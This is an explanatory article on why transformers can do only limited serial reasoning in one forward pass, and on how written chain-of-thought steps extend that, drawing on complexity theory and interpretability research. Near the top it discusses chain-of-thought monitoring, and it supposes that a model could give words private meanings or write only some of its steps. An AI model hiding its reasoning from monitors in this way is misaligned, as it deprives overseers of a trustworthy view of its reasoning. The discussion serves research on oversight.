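# Chain-of-thought tokens and the limit on how deeply a transformer can reason in one pass

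## How a transformer produces a token, and what a written step changes

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. The number of layers limits how many reasoning steps, each building on the one before, a model can complete before it must produce the next piece of text. A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate conclusion and taking that text as input, which makes the full stack available again for the next step. Researchers call the text written before an answer a chain of thought, and an answer given without one a direct answer.

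The limit also matters for oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a long enough sequence of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point, and people can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. They add that people may not understand it, since a model could in principle give words private meanings.

### From text to the next token

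A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. Each layer in turn updates these vectors, keeping one per token. The vector at a given token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, adds to each position's vector a blend of information from that position and earlier ones, weighted by relevance. The second, a small network called the MLP, transforms each vector separately. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, stress that attention is the only operation that mixes information across positions. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so information from lower layers can carry through to higher ones.

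After the final layer, the model turns the last position's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token from this distribution, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and generating a hundred tokens takes a hundred of them.

### Up and to the right

Picture the hidden states as a grid, with token positions running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, give the rule that fills in the grid. In slightly simplified notation, with h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ, it reads:

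h(i, ℓ) = Layer ℓ applied to h(0, ℓ−1), h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1)

Nothing to the right of position i appears in the formula, so information never moves left. Every input comes from layer ℓ−1, so every move goes up exactly one layer. A path from the bottom of an L-layer model to the top therefore has L moves, however many positions it crosses.

Dividing a chain of reasoning steps among the columns of earlier tokens doesn't get around the limit set by the number of layers. A prompt of a thousand tokens has a thousand columns, each with the full stack of layers, and the software stores their states (the "key-value cache") so that later tokens can consult them. One column can pass a result to the next, but each handover uses up a layer. If a result first appears after layer 10 in one column, the next column can read it no earlier than in its own layer 11. The cache doesn't change this, because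 it holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens, as Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) note in *State over Tokens*.

DeLise and Cromelin study models that keep only the most recent W positions in the cache. In these models, information can move at most W−1 positions to the right per layer, so over L layers it can travel at most L(W−1) positions. They also tested how far real models pass information along in this way. They put a secret code in a prompt, let the code's own stored state drop out of a 512-position cache, and asked for the code with four options to choose from. Mistral 7B picked correctly in 97% of trials and Muse Glimmer 30B in all of them, so later states had taken up the code's content. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

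Layers are a rough unit of depth, since a single layer contains many smaller operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 sequential operations at the longest input the model accepts. By their formula, making a prompt a thousand times longer adds only about 200 operations to this bound, because most of the extra work can be done in parallel.

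The way back down runs through sampling. The top layer determines the distribution, the distribution yields a token, and that token enters the next pass as an embedding, below layer 1. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out how narrow the passage is: one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state is a long vector. Whatever else the top layer had computed, including the runner-up candidates, stays behind in the upper rows. But the 17 bits arrive at the bottom, where every layer can still work on them. Prompt tokens also enter at the bottom, of course. They just can't contain anything the model has worked out, because they were there before it started. (Experimental designs that feed a hidden state from the top layer back into the bottom have a second way down,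 and the argument does not cover them.)

### One puzzle, answered twice

A small puzzle makes the difference concrete. The letters stand for statements, and an arrow means that if the first statement holds, so does the second:

D→E. P→Q. B→C. Q→E. A→B. C→D. R→B. A holds. Does E hold?

The answer is yes, by way of B, C and D. The puzzle has a proof depth of four, meaning that it takes four successive rounds of rule application to get from the given fact to E. The other three rules are distractors. One of them, Q→E, also ends in E but can't be applied because nothing establishes Q. Guessing from how the text looks is also risky, because removing C→D would change the answer to no but leave every letter in the text.

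Suppose a model has six layers and can follow one arrow per layer. That is a generous assumption, but small trained models come close to it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a small transformer trained to find paths through trees, whose attention climbed one level of the tree per layer.

To answer directly, the model must reach the answer at the last position of the prompt within one pass. In layer 1, the last position picks up the given fact, A, and each rule's right-hand letter picks up its left-hand letter, so the state at the B of A→B now represents "A gives B". In layer 2, the last position attends to the rule that starts from A and obtains B. It needs B before it can find the rule that starts from B, so it obtains C only in layer 3. It obtains D in layer 4 and E in layer 5. Layer 6 matches E against the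 letter in the question and produces "yes". Shuffling the rules does no harm, because they all lie to the left of the last position. But the chain uses every layer, so if the prompt added a rule E→F and asked about F, this model would run out of layers one step short.

If the model writes down each conclusion, the first pass is the same as before through layer 2, which produces B. The four layers above only need to carry B to the output, and the model writes "B". In the second pass, B is available from the start as an embedding, so layer 2 produces C.

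| Result | Direct answer: found in layer | Layers left | With writing: found in | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 4 | pass 1, layer 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | pass 2, layer 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | pass 3, layer 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1 | pass 4, layer 2 | 4 |
| "yes" | 6 | 0 | pass 5, layer 1 | 5 |

When the model writes out each step, the longest path from the fact to the answer runs through five passes of six layers each, or thirty layers in all. A rule E→F would add a sixth pass. The spare layers in each pass matter as much as the total, because a real model may need several layers to follow one arrow, and a model that writes can use several at every step.

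The model could answer directly in fewer layers than counted above. For any two rules, tokens in the later one can attend to the earlier one, so layer 2 could merge A→B with B→C into "A gives C" and, at the same time, C→D with D→E into "C gives E". Layer 3 could then join the two results. This shortcut saves one layer with four rules, but it would save more than fifty with sixty-four. The formal limit on a single pass therefore concerns problems for which no such shortcut is enough.

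A model also does not have to write every step it takes. Levy and colleagues compare it to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. That person might well do several sums in their head and write only the last result. In the puzzle, a model could follow two arrows per pass, writing "C" and then "E". Its text would be correct but would leave out half of the steps.

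### Where written steps came from

The explanation by layers is as old as the technique. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues suggested in *Show Your Work* (2021) that language models did badly at long addition and at predicting a program's output partly because they had to finish in one pass with a fixed number of layers. They trained models to write intermediate results, such as the digits and carries of schoolbook addition, in a "scratchpad" before the answer. On sums of numbers with up to eight digits, models above a certain size learned the task with a scratchpad, while models trained on bare answers failed at every size tested, up to a billion parameters. When models were trained to evaluate polynomials, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

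These gains have two causes, because the scratchpad gave the models more passes and also spelled out in training a method that the comparison models never saw. The scratchpad didn't always help. When Nye and colleagues trained on only 374 programming problems written by people, direct prediction of the output scored 10%, compared with 5% for the scratchpad.

Within a couple of months, the training turned out to be unnecessary for very large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. The method gave little or no improvement for models well below about 100 billion parameters or on problems that took a single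 step.

Two control experiments bear on why chain-of-thought prompting worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as no reasoning at all. Tracing the paths through the model predicts both results, because dots add passes but bring no result back to the bottom of the stack, and reasoning written after the answer comes too late to affect it. The dots are weaker evidence because these models hadn't been trained to use them. Developers have since moved on to training models to reason at length in writing before they answer.

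### Looking inside a pass

Readers can see the steps a model writes out. If it answers the puzzle directly, B, C and D don't appear in the text, so researchers have to examine its hidden states to find out whether it computed them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen value from hidden states. For the puzzle, one would collect the states at the last position after layer 3 from thousands of similar puzzles, label each state with its puzzle's second conclusion, and train the classifier to predict that label. If it succeeds on new puzzles, those states contain the conclusion in some recoverable form.

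The logit lens needs no extra training. It applies the model's own final step, which turns a hidden state into token probabilities, to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the model had ended there. It can miss information that the state holds in a form the final step does not decode.

Activation patching changes a model's computation instead of only reading it. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves part of its internal state, and pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Pasting a state from an intact run into a corrupted one shows whether that state is sufficient to restore the right answer, and pasting in the opposite direction shows whether it is necessary for that answer.

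A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model's prediction depends on it, because researchers train the probe separately after the model is finished (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet deleting that information from the hidden states had almost no effect. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by 1.4 points. The models may still use nesting depth, since further tests suggested that it helps to steer the attention.

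A probe's failure to read information from a state also does not prove that the model isn't using that state. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, probes read the total from the states at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states changed nothing. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, yet patching the states could change the model's count.

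## Why one forward pass can do only so many steps in sequence

The six-layer model of the puzzle had just enough layers to follow four arrows one after another. If it merged rules in parallel, it could follow many more with the same six layers. So the number of reasoning steps that fit into a forward pass depends on both the number of layers and how much of the problem can be done in parallel. Computer scientists were studying parallelism long before transformers existed, using an idealised machine called a circuit.

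### Circuits of fixed depth

A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, in which each gate computes a new bit from the bits wired into it. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth therefore measures the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, which is called serial depth. If all the gates on a level work at once, a circuit with a million gates and a depth of three finishes in three time steps.

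Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each input length n. In the three classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | fixed | Is at least one bit a 1? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | fixed | Is the number of 1s odd? |
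| NC1 | AND and OR with two inputs, and NOT | proportional to log n | What is the product of n permutations of five objects? |

A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Such gates let a circuit count the 1s in its input, and so determine whether their number is odd or even. AC0 circuits provably can't do that on long inputs. Circuits of two-input gates can compute majority if their depth grows with log n, so everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains more than TC0, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it.

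The limit on circuit size matters as much as the limit on depth. Without a size limit, a circuit of depth three could store the answer to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so shallow circuits could solve every problem.

### A transformer as a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. Their main assumption is "log precision", which means that each hidden state holds a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and the operations inside a layer need no more working memory than that. A state can therefore point to any position in the input but can't store the whole input.

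The proof builds the circuit layer by layer. A state of c·log₂ n bits can take only n^c different values, so a polynomial-size circuit can hold a complete table for any function of that state and read it in depth three. In each layer, one table scores how relevant each position is to each other position, a second weights the information by those scores, and a third computes the rest of the layer, including the MLP. Each layer also requires two sums of n numbers, which majority gates can compute in some fixed depth s. One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2s, and a model with L layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2s)L, where the extra 3 is for the embeddings. This total does not depend on the input length n.

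Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the fact that transformers process all positions at once, which is also what makes them practical to train at scale. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit. The assumption about precision doesn't seem to weaken the result, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

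Real hardware rounds after every addition, whereas earlier proofs in effect took the exact sum and rounded once at the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, analysed rounding after each step, with the terms added in a fixed order. If the number of bits in each number stays constant as the input length n grows, the upper bound drops to AC0, because a rounded sum can get stuck. Adding the same amount repeatedly moves the sum in one direction until rounding cancels each new addition, so the sum can't keep alternating between odd and even. With log n bits and no exponent (fixed-point numbers), the TC0 bound still holds. Li and colleagues left open whether it holds for log-precision numbers with an exponent, the format closer to practice.

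The AC0 bound is the stronger of the two, but it has less to do with reasoning in sequence. Telling whether a count is odd or even doesn't require a long chain of dependent steps, and a model under this bound fails at it because its numbers have too little precision. The TC0 bound allows for counting, so a problem beyond it must be hard for a reason other than counting.

### Shuffling five cups

The standard candidate for such a problem is a word problem, the task of multiplying a long sequence of group elements. One example is working out where each of five cups in a row ends up after a list of n instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front". The 120 possible rearrangements of five objects form the group S5. The half that an even number of swaps can produce form the smaller group A5.

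Some word problems look sequential but can be solved without following the steps one by one. Counting the flips of a switch shows whether a light is on after a thousand of them. With three or four cups, the order of the instructions matters, but a fixed number of rounds of counting still gives the answer. Mathematicians call the groups in these problems solvable, and the smallest group that is not solvable is A5.

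David Barrington proved in 1986 that the S5 problem is as hard as anything in NC1, because simple circuits of fixed depth can translate every NC1 problem into a list of shuffles. The translation represents "true" by a particular shuffle and "false" by doing nothing. An AND gate becomes a sequence of four steps: shuffle a, shuffle b, undo a, undo b. If either input is false, its shuffle and undo are both missing, and the remaining steps cancel out. Something remains only if both inputs are true. With five cups and well-chosen shuffles, what remains is a shuffle of the same kind, which can serve as an input to the next gate. With four cups or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves nothing.

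If a log-precision transformer of fixed depth could multiply sequences of S5 elements of every length in one pass, the S5 problem would lie in TC0, and by Barrington's theorem so would all of NC1. The claim that such a transformer can't do this therefore depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. For constant-precision models with step-by-step rounding, the claim needs no conjecture, because the S5 problem is known to lie outside AC0.

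The conjecture may be settled soon. In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result concerns different classes but is the same general type of separation.

### Many steps in few layers

It is tempting to read all this as "one layer per reasoning step". The merging shortcut shows why that is wrong. The puzzle's rules were D→E, P→Q, B→C, Q→E, A→B, C→D and R→B, and the path from A to E has four arrows. Joining every pair of rules that fit together, and then doing the same with the results, gives:

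| Round | New combined rules | Longest chain covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the seven given rules | 1 arrow |
| 1 | A→C, B→D, C→E, P→E, R→C | 2 arrows |
| 2 | A→D, A→E, B→E, R→D, R→E | 4 arrows |

Two rounds produce A→E. Since the reach doubles each time, a chain of k arrows takes about log₂ k rounds, which is six for 64 arrows and ten for a thousand. This method also does unneeded work. Four of the ten combined rules in the table start from P or R, which can't help get from A to E. In general, n statements have n² possible pairs, each with n possible go-betweens, which makes 512 combinations for the puzzle's eight letters. This extra work is less of a problem for a transformer than extra layers would be, because it can compute the combinations in parallel.

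Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, tested the idea on a task they call k-hop, in which the model makes k hops through a string of letters, such as "baebcabebdea". The first hop goes from the last letter, a, back to the previous a and then to the letter after it, b. The second hop goes from that b back to the previous b and then to the letter after it, c. The task appears to require k steps in sequence because each hop starts where the previous one ended, but Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that does it in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), with a single attention head per layer.

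Trained models learned much the same solution. On strings of 100 letters, models with four layers learned to do up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six layers up to 16, the most in the experiment. Their attention patterns also matched intermediate results of the construction.

Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that models that are narrow relative to k need at least about log k layers. This evidence depends on another conjecture, which holds that a network of computers, each with a small memory, needs about log n rounds of messages to tell one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2 nodes.

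In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues had earlier shown that the trick works for every automaton. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads; the row of cups is one example. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, and two such functions can be combined into one before the starting state is known. By merging these functions in pairs, a transformer can simulate an automaton reading T symbols with about log T layers, instead of tracking the state through T updates. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than T a shortcut.

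Many automata allow even shallower shortcuts. A single layer can tell whether a light is on after a series of flips, since attention can sum the flips and the MLP can check whether the sum is odd or even. Two layers can track someone who steps left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, regardless of the length of the corridor or the walk. If the groups inside an automaton are all solvable, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. For other automata, including the one that tracks the five cups, no fixed-depth shortcut exists unless TC0 equals NC1.

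Trained models also found shortcuts, but these were fragile. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. On the light-switch task, however, accuracy fell when flips were more or less common than in training, or when the sequences were longer. The models had apparently learned to count the flips and then look up whether the count was odd, which fails for counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which updates one state symbol by symbol, kept perfect accuracy in both tests.

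### Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers that repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. They proved that depth proportional to log n is enough to simulate any finite automaton, including the five cups. It is also enough to solve graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path leads from one node to another. The puzzle is a graph connectivity problem, with statements as nodes and rules as arrows.

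Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for simulating an automaton on n symbols needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers in an ordinary model, where each layer has its own weights. The 32 layers of the open model OLMo 7B are therefore enough for 64 symbols, and the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B are enough for about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000 because they don't round the logarithm up.) Their construction for graph connectivity needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n nodes, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle about two billion.

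The figures for graphs are less impressive than they look. The construction checks every possible intermediate node for every pair of nodes in parallel. To make room for this, it adds n³ filler tokens, which carry no information, to the input for a graph with n nodes. A graph with 128 nodes needs about two million of them. Some of the construction's attention heads also attend to later positions, which an ordinary language model can't do.

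Merrill and Sabharwal trained models on sequences of permutations from the group A5 and recorded how far into a sequence each model could compute the running product with at least 95% accuracy. In models of 6 to 24 layers, that length doubled with about every 4.8 additional layers. The automaton construction needs 4 layers per doubling, so the trained models came close to what the theory allows. By their fitted line, 24 layers correspond to roughly 310 permutations in a single pass. Width helped far less, since doubling the size of the hidden states in six-layer models added only about seven permutations. Their theory predicts this contrast, because a model of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in n.

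Doubling does not work for every problem. Each rule in the puzzle has one condition. If some had two, as in "if B and C hold, so does D", joining two such rules would give a rule with three conditions, joining those would give even longer lists, and the number of possible combined rules would grow very quickly. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses, and checking whether a set of them is consistent is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers with log n layers can't solve it either, unless every polynomial-time problem is highly parallelizable. It is widely assumed that some are not, but this too is unproved. The number of layers a deduction needs therefore depends on the form of its rules as well as on its proof depth.

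### What the theorems mean for a finite model

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but a real model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. At any fixed length, every problem has a shallow circuit, even if that circuit is just a gigantic lookup table, so it makes no sense to call a particular list of 50 shuffles "outside TC0". Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged in their 2022 paper that transformers may solve such problems easily when the inputs are short.

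If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any transformer there are lengths at which it gets at least one sequence of shuffles wrong when it answers in one pass. The theorem doesn't give those lengths, which might exceed any input the model will ever receive. It also doesn't give the share of sequences the model gets wrong. It concerns exact solutions, so a model that is right 99% of the time does not contradict it. The positive results show by construction that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, or may find a fragile version, as with the light switch.

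The TC0 bound also covers only a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their setup excludes models that read their own earlier output, which is the case where written steps can help.

### Counting operations in Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted elementary operations to bound the opaque serial depth of a particular model, Gemma 3 27B. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequential computation a system can do between two points that people can read, so it depends on which points count as readable. For an ordinary language model they choose the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass and restarts with every token written. Designs that feed back hidden states instead of words can do much longer sequential computations between readable points.

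The length of a computation here means the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that performs it. The gates operate on ordinary numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. Because a gate takes at most two inputs, adding n numbers requires a tree of additions with depth log₂ n, rounded up. This length therefore grows with the length of the input, whereas in the TC0 proof a sum of any size has a fixed depth.

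Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

- First hidden layer: one multiplication and one ReLU, depth 2.
- Second hidden layer: one multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers, and one ReLU, depth 4.
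- Output: one multiplication and two rounds of addition, depth 3.

The total is 9. Widening each hidden layer to eight units would double the number of ReLUs but add only 2 to the depth, because each of the two sums would need one more round of addition.

The same counting works for a transformer with L layers, hidden states of D numbers and an input of T tokens. Most operations inside a layer multiply vectors by weight matrices. Each resulting number is a sum of about D products, which takes a depth of roughly log₂ D. Attention also sums over positions twice, once to normalise the relevance scores and once to combine information from those positions, and each sum takes a depth of log₂ T. All positions are processed in parallel, so a longer input adds no other depth. One layer therefore has a depth proportional to log T + log D. Since the layers run one after another, the whole pass has a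 depth of O(L(log T + log D)), where O means "at most proportional to".

The smallest of four Gemma 3 models has a total depth of 4,490 by hand calculation. It has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole input, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum input length. The embedding and output stages add the remaining 48.

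| Model | Layers | Numbers per hidden state | Upper bound on depth | Per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 4,490 | 173 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 | 6,206 | 183 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 3,840 | 8,754 | 182 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 5,376 | 11,662 | 188 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Nearly all of the increase in depth comes from additional layers, so counting layers would have given almost the same result within this family. The finer measure is more useful for comparing different designs, though such comparisons need care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program to do the counting, and its results are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a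 similar number per token. They take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models tend to be shallower, but their example also has only 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they computed the mixture-of-experts model's depth for an input of just 512 tokens.

All these figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the depth of the circuit that the model's design suggests, and a different circuit might compute the same function in less depth. The minimum depth is usually infeasible to find, because that would require searching all possible circuits.

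Each operation also does far less than a reasoning step. Of the 169 operations in a typical layer of the smallest Gemma, 82 only rescale vectors to keep their numbers in a suitable range. Following one arrow of the puzzle takes at least one round of attention, and hence a layer. With the same bound of 4,490 operations, the model's 26 layers could follow 26 arrows at one per layer, or a chain of 67 million if each layer perfectly doubled the number of arrows covered.

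## What written steps add, in theory

When a model reads its own output, the TC0 bound applies to each pass separately, and the number of passes becomes a resource like time or memory. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates, however deep, if it writes T tokens. Its hidden states can use constant-precision numbers, and the size of those states needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length.

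### One token per gate

The construction numbers the circuit's inputs first, then its gates, placing each gate after any gates whose outputs it uses. The model writes the gates' outputs in this order, one token per gate. It gets the circuit's wiring from its position encodings, vectors that a transformer adds to the embeddings to mark each token's place in the text. Here, the encoding at each position also holds the type of the next gate and the numbers assigned to its inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, the MLP applies the gate, and the model writes the result.

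Take a circuit with three inputs and five gates that outputs 1 if the third input is 1 and exactly one of the first two is 1. The inputs, in positions 1 to 3, are 1, 0 and 1.

| Last position read | Next gate, from the position encoding | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gate 4: AND of positions 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Gate 5: NOT of position 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Gate 6: OR of positions 1 and 2 | 1, 0 | 1 |
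| 6 | Gate 7: AND of positions 5 and 6 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Gate 8: AND of positions 7 and 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The last token is the answer. The longest path runs through gates 4, 5, 7 and 8, so the circuit has a depth of four. To answer directly, the model would have to compute all four levels in one pass. With written steps, it computes one gate per pass, so a circuit a thousand gates deep would take more tokens but no more layers.

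Gate 6 gets its own token even though the model could have computed it at the same time as gate 4, so the length of the chain depends on the number of gates, not the circuit's depth. This is wasteful, since a real pass can compute far more than one gate. For models with log precision and hidden states that may grow polynomially with n, Li and colleagues proved that T written tokens give exactly the same power as a circuit of T + 1 gates, each of which can carry out any computation in TC0.

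The theorem is about what a transformer has the capacity to compute. Its construction uses a separate model for each input length and stores the whole circuit in that model's position encodings, so the weights contain the procedure for solving the problem before the model writes its first token.

### How many steps buy how much

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) set a harder condition by requiring one fixed set of weights to handle inputs of every length. What such a model can do depends on how the number of written steps grows with the input length n.

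| Written steps | What becomes possible | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | TC0 |
| About log n | No known example | L, the problems solvable with about log n bits of working memory |
| About n | Simulating any finite automaton, including the five cups | Problems solvable in roughly n² time and with about n bits of memory |
| About n² | Finding whether a path joins two nodes of a directed graph | Problems solvable in roughly n⁴ time |
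| Any polynomial in n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, including Horn clauses | The same class, so the match is exact |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because so few chains are possible. If each token is a 0 or a 1, a chain of c·log₂ n tokens can take only n^c forms. As Li and colleagues point out, a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. This check takes a fixed depth, so a model that uses fixed-point numbers with log precision stays within TC0.

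Depth proportional to log n is enough for a transformer to solve graph connectivity, but writing log n tokens at fixed depth is not, unless a standard conjecture about the complexity class L is false. An extra layer updates the hidden states at every position at once, while an extra token feeds only a few bits back into the model.

In the automaton construction with n steps, the model reads the list of shuffles, then writes the arrangement of the cups after the first shuffle, after the second, and so on. In each pass, the latest arrangement is the newest input token, attention fetches the next shuffle, and the MLP looks up the resulting arrangement.

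For the higher rungs, the model simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. At each step the model writes down only what changed: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The next pass must work out which symbol is now under the head. Attention averages the moves so far instead of summing them, so the head's location comes out divided by the number of tokens. Cell 3 appears as 3/10 after 10 tokens and as 3/20 after 20. To match the two, the model pairs 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20, then rescales each pair to a standard length. Both pairs point in the direction (3, 1), so they become identical. The model can then find the last time the head was at cell 3 and read the symbol written there.

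These constructions need some changes to the standard transformer. Each attention head must average evenly over the positions with the highest score and ignore the rest. The layers must be able to normalise a chosen part of the hidden state instead of all of it. The Turing machine construction also requires that no position attend to itself. The upper limits in the table don't depend on these changes, so they are safer to rely on.

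*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies more familiar tasks. Written steps let a transformer solve a problem in modular arithmetic that it probably can't solve in one pass. They also let it do dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and reuses their answers. For instance, the shortest route to a junction can be worked out from the shortest routes to the junctions just before it. The chain lists each answer after the ones it depends on, just as the circuit construction does with gates.

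### How long a chain has to be

All of these results show that some number of steps is enough. It is harder to prove that a shorter chain would fail.

Sanford and colleagues worked out how many written tokens a one-layer transformer needs for their k-hop task, where each hop through a string starts from the letter that the previous hop reached. The model needs at least k tokens unless it is very large, and about k tokens are enough. Their earlier construction does the task without any written tokens, using ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. A transformer can therefore make sixteen hops with either six layers and no written tokens, or one layer and about sixteen tokens.

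The exception for large models is broad. For k hops through a string of N letters, it covers any model in which the size of the hidden state, times the number of heads, times the bits per number, is at least on the order of N/k⁶. Since 16⁶ is about 17 million, the bound places no restriction on models making sixteen hops through the 100-letter strings in Sanford and colleagues' experiments. It matters only when the input is enormously longer than the number of hops. They left chains in models with more than one layer for future work.

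In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues proved lower bounds for any fixed number of layers without relying on unproved conjectures. In their model of a transformer, each attention head reads only the position with the highest score.

| Task | Chain must grow at least like | Known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s among N bits odd? (parity) | N | N |
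| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N, for the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Path between two nodes in a graph with E edges and V nodes | E log V | E log V |

The multiplication method taught in school takes about N² steps, but the bound allows for fewer. The chain of length N log N uses the Fourier transform instead.

Even if a head reads only one position at a time, the whole input can influence which position it reads, so counting reads is not enough to prove the bound for parity. For example, a single head can tell whether N bits are all 1s by looking for a 0. The proof limits this influence by fixing some of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention away from the rest. Each hidden state then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with N. If the chain is much shorter than N, fixing a few more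 bits determines every token in it, and hence the answer, while a large share of the bits are still free to change. But flipping any free bit changes the parity, so a chain that short can't compute it.

Unlike these idealised heads, real attention can average over many positions. The one-layer shortcut for the light switch relies on this averaging, so the parity bound does not show that an actual transformer needs a chain for parity. Amiri and colleagues defend their model by arguing that heads in trained language models often focus on a few positions. Their experiments were also in line with the bound. On strings of up to 500 bits, trained models succeeded if they wrote the running parity after every one, two or three bits, but not if they skipped many more. Their paper left open whether a more realistic model of attention would allow much shorter chains that training can still find.

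### Why dots are not steps

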